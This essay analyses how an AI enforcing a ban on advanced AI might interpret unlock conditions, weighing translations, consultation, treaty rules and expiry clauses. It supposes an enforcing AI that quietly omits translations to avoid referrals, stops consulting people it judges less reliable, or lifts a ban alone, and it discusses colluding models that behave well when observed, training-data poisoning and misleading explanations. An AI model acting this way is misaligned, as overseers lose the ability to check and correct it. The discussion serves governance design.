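Adding translations helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a danger. If the failures are independent, five translations will all miss it once in 100,000 cases, but if they all miss the same dangers, the chance is still one in ten.

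### Looking for blind spots

Before lifting the ban, the enforcing AI or a rival team of people and AI systems could look for a shared blind spot by trying to describe something dangerous that would pass every translation on the list. A group of harmless-looking models that plan together is a fairly obvious answer, at least for someone who already knows that AI models can exchange messages. A danger that depended on an undiscovered concept would be much harder to find this way.

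Another option is to lift the ban in stages. Officials could allow the 5,000 models to run at one site for a year while observers read their messages. System Y's aim develops over weeks of exchanges, so the observers might notice it even if nobody had questioned the word "model". This doesn't work if the group behaves well while people are watching.

The rule for keeping the ban also has a flaw. If researchers stop believing that AI systems have goals, every translation that mentions goals will fail and the enforcing AI will never refer the case. To prevent this, the ban could require a referral every ten years, even when all the translations agree that it should stay.

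The procedure also gives the enforcing AI considerable power because it writes the list of translations. By leaving out one awkward translation, it could avoid a referral while appearing to follow every step. Drafters could reduce this power by requiring the AI to publish its list and letting governments, developers and outside researchers add to it. The AI could then cause unnecessary referrals but could not easily prevent one. But it would still describe the facts of each case, and people who rely on its description may not know what it has left out.

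Developers can already test whether an AI system stops when an instruction is unclear. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, includes requests with several plausible meanings, and the agent should not guess between them when a mistake could affect security or cost money. These requests contain phrases such as "the other one" that an attentive agent can recognize as ambiguous, but nothing in the reports on System Y would alert the agent in the same way.

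### The cost of each mistake

Whether the AI should refer a case or follow the most likely translation depends on how much each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the condition's aim has been met, so that the danger has gone. Let U be the loss from a false unlock and D the loss from a false lock. Lifting the ban has an expected loss of (1 − p)U, and holding it has an expected loss of pD. Lifting is therefore better only when

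> (1 − p)U < pD, or equivalently p > U/(U + D)

Suppose lifting the ban while the danger remains would lose 1,000 units (U), and keeping it after the danger has gone would lose 10 (D). An enforcing AI should then lift the ban only if its probability that the danger has gone is above 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. If it is 95% sure, it would expect to lose 50 by lifting the ban and 9.5 by keeping it, so it should keep it. A consultation that loses 1 and settles the matter is better than either.

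With these numbers, consulting is better than holding when p is above 0.1 and better than lifting when p is below 0.999. The AI should therefore ask even when it is 99.5% sure that the danger has gone, since lifting would then have an expected loss of 5. If every translation agrees, however, translate-and-refer lifts the ban without asking.

The calculation is therefore a reason to change the procedure. Agreement between translations could be enough for a permit that officials can withdraw, but lifting the whole ban should always require a referral. With System Y, someone would at least see the audits before the ban ended, but they would still have to think to ask about the group.

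The table shows how the expected losses change under other assumptions, with p at 0.95 and U at 1,000 throughout. In the first four rows, a false lock causes a loss of 1 a year for ten years, until the next review.

| Situation | Lift now | Hold | Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, correct answer | 50 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Correct answer after two years | 50 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Immediate answer, wrong one time in ten | 50 | 9.5 | 6.95 |
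| Immediate answer, wrong one time in five | 50 | 9.5 | 12.9 |
| False lock costs 1,000 a year, correct answer after one year | 50 | 9,500 | 951 |
| Nobody to ask, and a false lock lasts 100 years | 50 | 95 | Impossible |

A slow answer makes little difference if delay does little harm. If each year of delay causes a loss of 1, the consultation would have to take almost nine years before holding without asking became the better choice.

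If the harm from a false lock is 1,000 a year, however, lifting the ban at once is better than waiting more than about 19 days for an answer. Someone might accept that figure if they expected advanced AI to prevent millions of deaths, or feared that a rival was secretly building it. The threshold for lifting also falls to about 9%, so an AI that used the figure would end the ban while it still thought the danger was probably there. People who want the ban lifted have a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm of delay. The drafters could guard against this by writing the required level of confidence into the ban, but people would then probably argue about the estimate of p instead.

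When nobody can be asked, the choice depends on how long the ban would otherwise stay locked. If the ban causes a loss of 1 a year, holding it is better if people will be able to review the decision within about 53 years, and otherwise lifting it is better. An isolated AI could use this reasoning to end a ban that it was only 95% sure was unnecessary. If a false unlock could kill everyone, a loss of 1,000 is far too low. With U, the loss from a false unlock, set at a million, the AI would have to be 99.99% sure before lifting the ban was better than holding it for a century. It is hard to imagine evidence that could justify such confidence in an estimate involving unfamiliar technology.

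### When the AI trusts itself more than its judges

Consulting people also becomes worse than holding if they are wrong more than about one time in seven. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a similar choice, in which a robot can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. The robot benefits from letting the human decide when it is unsure what the human wants and the human is good at choosing it. If the human often chooses badly and the robot is fairly certain what the human wants, it may do better by acting or switching itself off without asking.

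In the paper's simple model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That assumption is too optimistic for an AI ban, because companies and governments would have much to gain by misleading the people who decide.

An enforcing AI that thought it had better judgment than those people would have a reason to stop asking them, and it might become more confident in its own judgment as it learned. Its makers should therefore require referrals outright and not let it decide each time whether a referral is worthwhile. They would still need to make sure the AI obeyed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave, but notes that training sometimes fails to make a system behave as its developer intended.

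### An AI that reads its own goals

In Goertzel's proposal, the AI Nanny interprets its own instructions. One of its goals is a strong inhibition against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This resembles consulting people, except that the Nanny predicts their answer and doesn't have to ask. If people knew that it planned to lift the ban and that System Y had passed 5,000 audits, most might approve. The Nanny could predict their opinion correctly while the danger remained, like the human simulator in the vault example.

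The planned handover after at most 200 years is a weak unlock condition, because nothing in the list of goals requires the more intelligent successor to be safe. If people still haven't solved the hard problems by then, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. This would let people correct the wording with two centuries of hindsight, but they would have to act before the successor took over.

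*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a journal version of the idea, describes a delay that might be permanent or last until humanity better understood how to bring about a good Singularity, meaning a transformation of the world by AI far more intelligent than people. That condition doesn't depend on any particular technology. But someone still has to judge whether humanity understands enough, and a Nanny that misunderstood its goals could misjudge that too.

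If people solved the problem after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel thinks the wait would matter little, because the Nanny would also be working to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. In terms of the calculation, he expects D to be small. An AI that only enforced a ban would provide none of these benefits, so a needless delay would do more harm.

According to the LessWrong entry on the Nanny, the AI researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a Friendly AI, one that reliably acts in people's interests. If so, by the time anyone could trust a machine to read an unlock condition as intended, they might already have met much of the condition. Goertzel replies to a similar objection that it is easier to keep an AI's goals fixed if it doesn't radically modify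 itself. That seems plausible, but an AI with stable goals could still misapply them to System Y. When critics asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw soon after launch, Goertzel answered "Oops." He recommends getting a feel for the system before giving it too much power.

### Asking the authors

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers how institutions run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, could keep to their founders' goals for a very long time. With sufficiently advanced technology, the founders could supplement a written text with digital copies of human minds, or with records detailed enough to show what the founders meant. The institution could consult these whenever the wording was unclear.

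Drafters can already record how they would decide many invented cases, though nobody can copy a human mind today. *First human upload as AI Nanny* goes further than storing minds for consultation and proposes making the enforcer itself an *upload*, a working digital copy of a human brain, on the grounds that it would be more like humans and so less risky. The upload would start with human concepts, but after decades of continuous work they might no longer match anyone else's.

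Stored copies of the drafters may judge new facts badly. A drafter copied in 2026 and woken in 2076 would know nothing about 50 years of AI research, and whoever explained it could steer the answer. One solution is for living experts to describe what System X does and for the drafters to say only what they had been trying to prevent. Two sides with opposing interests could also each brief a separate copy of the same drafter. If the copies gave different answers, the briefings would probably be the cause, since the copies started out identical, and the enforcing AI should not rely on either answer.

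In System Y's case, a stored author who learned about the shared plan would presumably want to keep the ban. But someone would still have to discover the plan, and an author who saw only the audits might be especially easy to reassure because they wrote the test that System Y passed.

The authors may also disagree with one another, as the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence do about what would justify lifting the ban. It isn't obvious that people in 2076 should be governed by the views of people from 2026 just because those views are still available. The case for deferring to the authors is stronger when they are warning about a catastrophe than when they are expressing a view about unemployment. Waking copies of people to answer questions would also raise serious ethical problems if the copies were conscious.

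### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Such an agent mainly limits its own actions, although a treaty could also require governments to use some agents to monitor privately owned agents. Either way, the agent has to interpret the treaty.

An enforcing AI could interpret the condition under the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. It would give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. It would also have to consider later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, or the result is manifestly absurd, it could turn to the records of the negotiations. This combines literal and purposive reading with a limited form of consultation.

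Under a related principle of *effectiveness*, a reader choosing between two interpretations should prefer the one that lets the treaty have its intended effect. For System X, this counts against treating each day as a separate run, because the limit would then never apply. For System Z, it counts against requiring an audit of weights that don't exist, because nobody could meet the condition. The principle doesn't help with System Y, since the treaty appears to be working as intended.

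An agent that considers how governments have applied a treaty can be misled by false evidence. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research on the Pravda network, which published up to 10,000 pro-Russian propaganda articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Someone who wanted to end an AI ban could flood the web with false claims that governments now considered its condition met. The article suggests limiting agents to authenticated records of what governments have done.

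An agent's explanation of its reasoning may also be misleading. In experiments the article describes, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models to identify rules of international law that arise from how states behave. The models correctly described the method for doing this but had instead run a general literature search that included reports by nonprofits. An enforcing AI could likewise reach its conclusion some other way and then produce a careful list of translations. The article accepts that very capable agents might defend bad interpretations too skilfully for people to notice, and considers today's agents too unreliable for the job.

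Governments could instead give key terms special definitions and set up a tribunal whose rulings the agents had to follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases in advance, and a ruling on System Y would remove that one blind spot. The agents could also predict how the tribunal would rule, as some proposals for law-following AI allow. That would save time on routine permits, but predictions based on past rulings are least reliable for a new kind of system. Relying on them also removes the chance that a judge will notice something the AI missed.

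A tribunal can depart from what the governments that created it intended, or stop working. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization took on a larger interpretive role than its founding treaty seemed to give it, and the United States eventually blocked the appointment of new members. Since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear appeals. If an AI ban named a body like this to interpret its conditions, the enforcing AI could have nobody to ask.

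### When "the parties" is unclear

An instruction to consult a treaty's parties can itself become unclear. The Soviet Union, one of the two parties to the ABM Treaty, ceased to exist in 1991. In 1997 the United States signed a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty, but the memorandum never took effect. An enforcing AI with orders to consult the Soviet Union would have had to decide which of these governments to consult instead.

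The meaning of "consent" could change as well. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty might keep interpretations consistent by defining the relevant practice as that of other treaty-following AI systems. If governments also left most treaty decisions to such systems, the parties' consent to lifting a ban could come to mean agreement among several AI systems.

The drafters could name particular offices, set rules of succession, and require recorded votes by human officials. Those terms might also shift eventually, but the enforcing AI could check them long before it needed them. It could contact everyone on its list each year with a practice case and report any doubt about who held an office or whether an answer came from a person. There might then be time to change the treaty while somebody still had clear authority to do so.

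### A body that can change the words

The enforcing AI could also refer cases to a body that can amend the condition, as the councils in the draft superintelligence treaties can. Such a body can permanently replace a concept that has failed, whereas a tribunal has to interpret the existing wording.

The International Whaling Commission, which *Treaty-Following AI* gives as an example, can amend parts of the 1946 whaling convention. In 1982 it voted to pause commercial whaling and promised to reassess the decision by 1990. The pause is still in force, and lifting it requires three-quarters of the votes. Norway, which had formally objected, hunts whales commercially anyway, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

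Members who wanted to protect whale stocks until they recovered may regard this as a false lock, but members who believe that killing whales is wrong don't, because they think its aim has not been met. The members disagreed about the purpose of the pause, not the meaning of "whale", and a minority large enough to block a change could keep the pause in place. The same could happen to an AI ban if some governments first supported it because of the danger and later came to value it for protecting jobs.

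An amending body also weakens the protection of fixed goals, because anyone who gains control of its votes can rewrite the ban. A waiting period of a year or two before changes take effect would give other governments time to respond, but it would also delay urgent corrections.

### Expiry unless renewed

A ban could instead end on a fixed date unless the parties renewed it. They could vote on whether the danger still justified a ban without having to agree on what "weights" meant in 2076. This makes the ban much less likely to become permanent by mistake, and it works even if none of the terms in the original condition still fit.

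The main objection is that a ban might end through neglect or deadlock. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. If an AI ban came up for renewal every five years, with a 2% chance each time of lapsing by accident, the chance of at least one accidental lapse in 50 years would be about 18%. When U is 1,000 and D is 10, the ban should not end by default when no one renews it.

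Careful drafting can reduce this risk. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Letting it expire at that point was not one of the options, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. This removed the risk of a lapse, but it also left no scheduled occasion for deciding whether the treaty should end.

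Drafters could also let the definitions expire while the ban itself continued. For example, if the definition of "training run" had to be renewed every five years and the parties missed a renewal, the enforcing AI would refer every case that depended on it to the parties. Neglect would then delay decisions rather than lift the ban by mistake. But if the parties had stopped answering, even harmless projects would remain banned.

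The approaches differ in what happens when nobody answers or acts:

| Who reads or renews the condition | What happens if nobody answers or acts |
|---|---|
| The AI itself, as in Goertzel's proposal | Control passes to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
| Stored authors | They can still answer, but may have only the enforcing AI to brief them |
| A tribunal | The AI holds the ban or predicts a ruling, depending on its instructions |
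| An amending body | The old wording stays in force |
| Parties voting on renewal of the ban | The ban ends |
| Parties voting on renewal of the definitions | The ban stays, and unclear cases wait |
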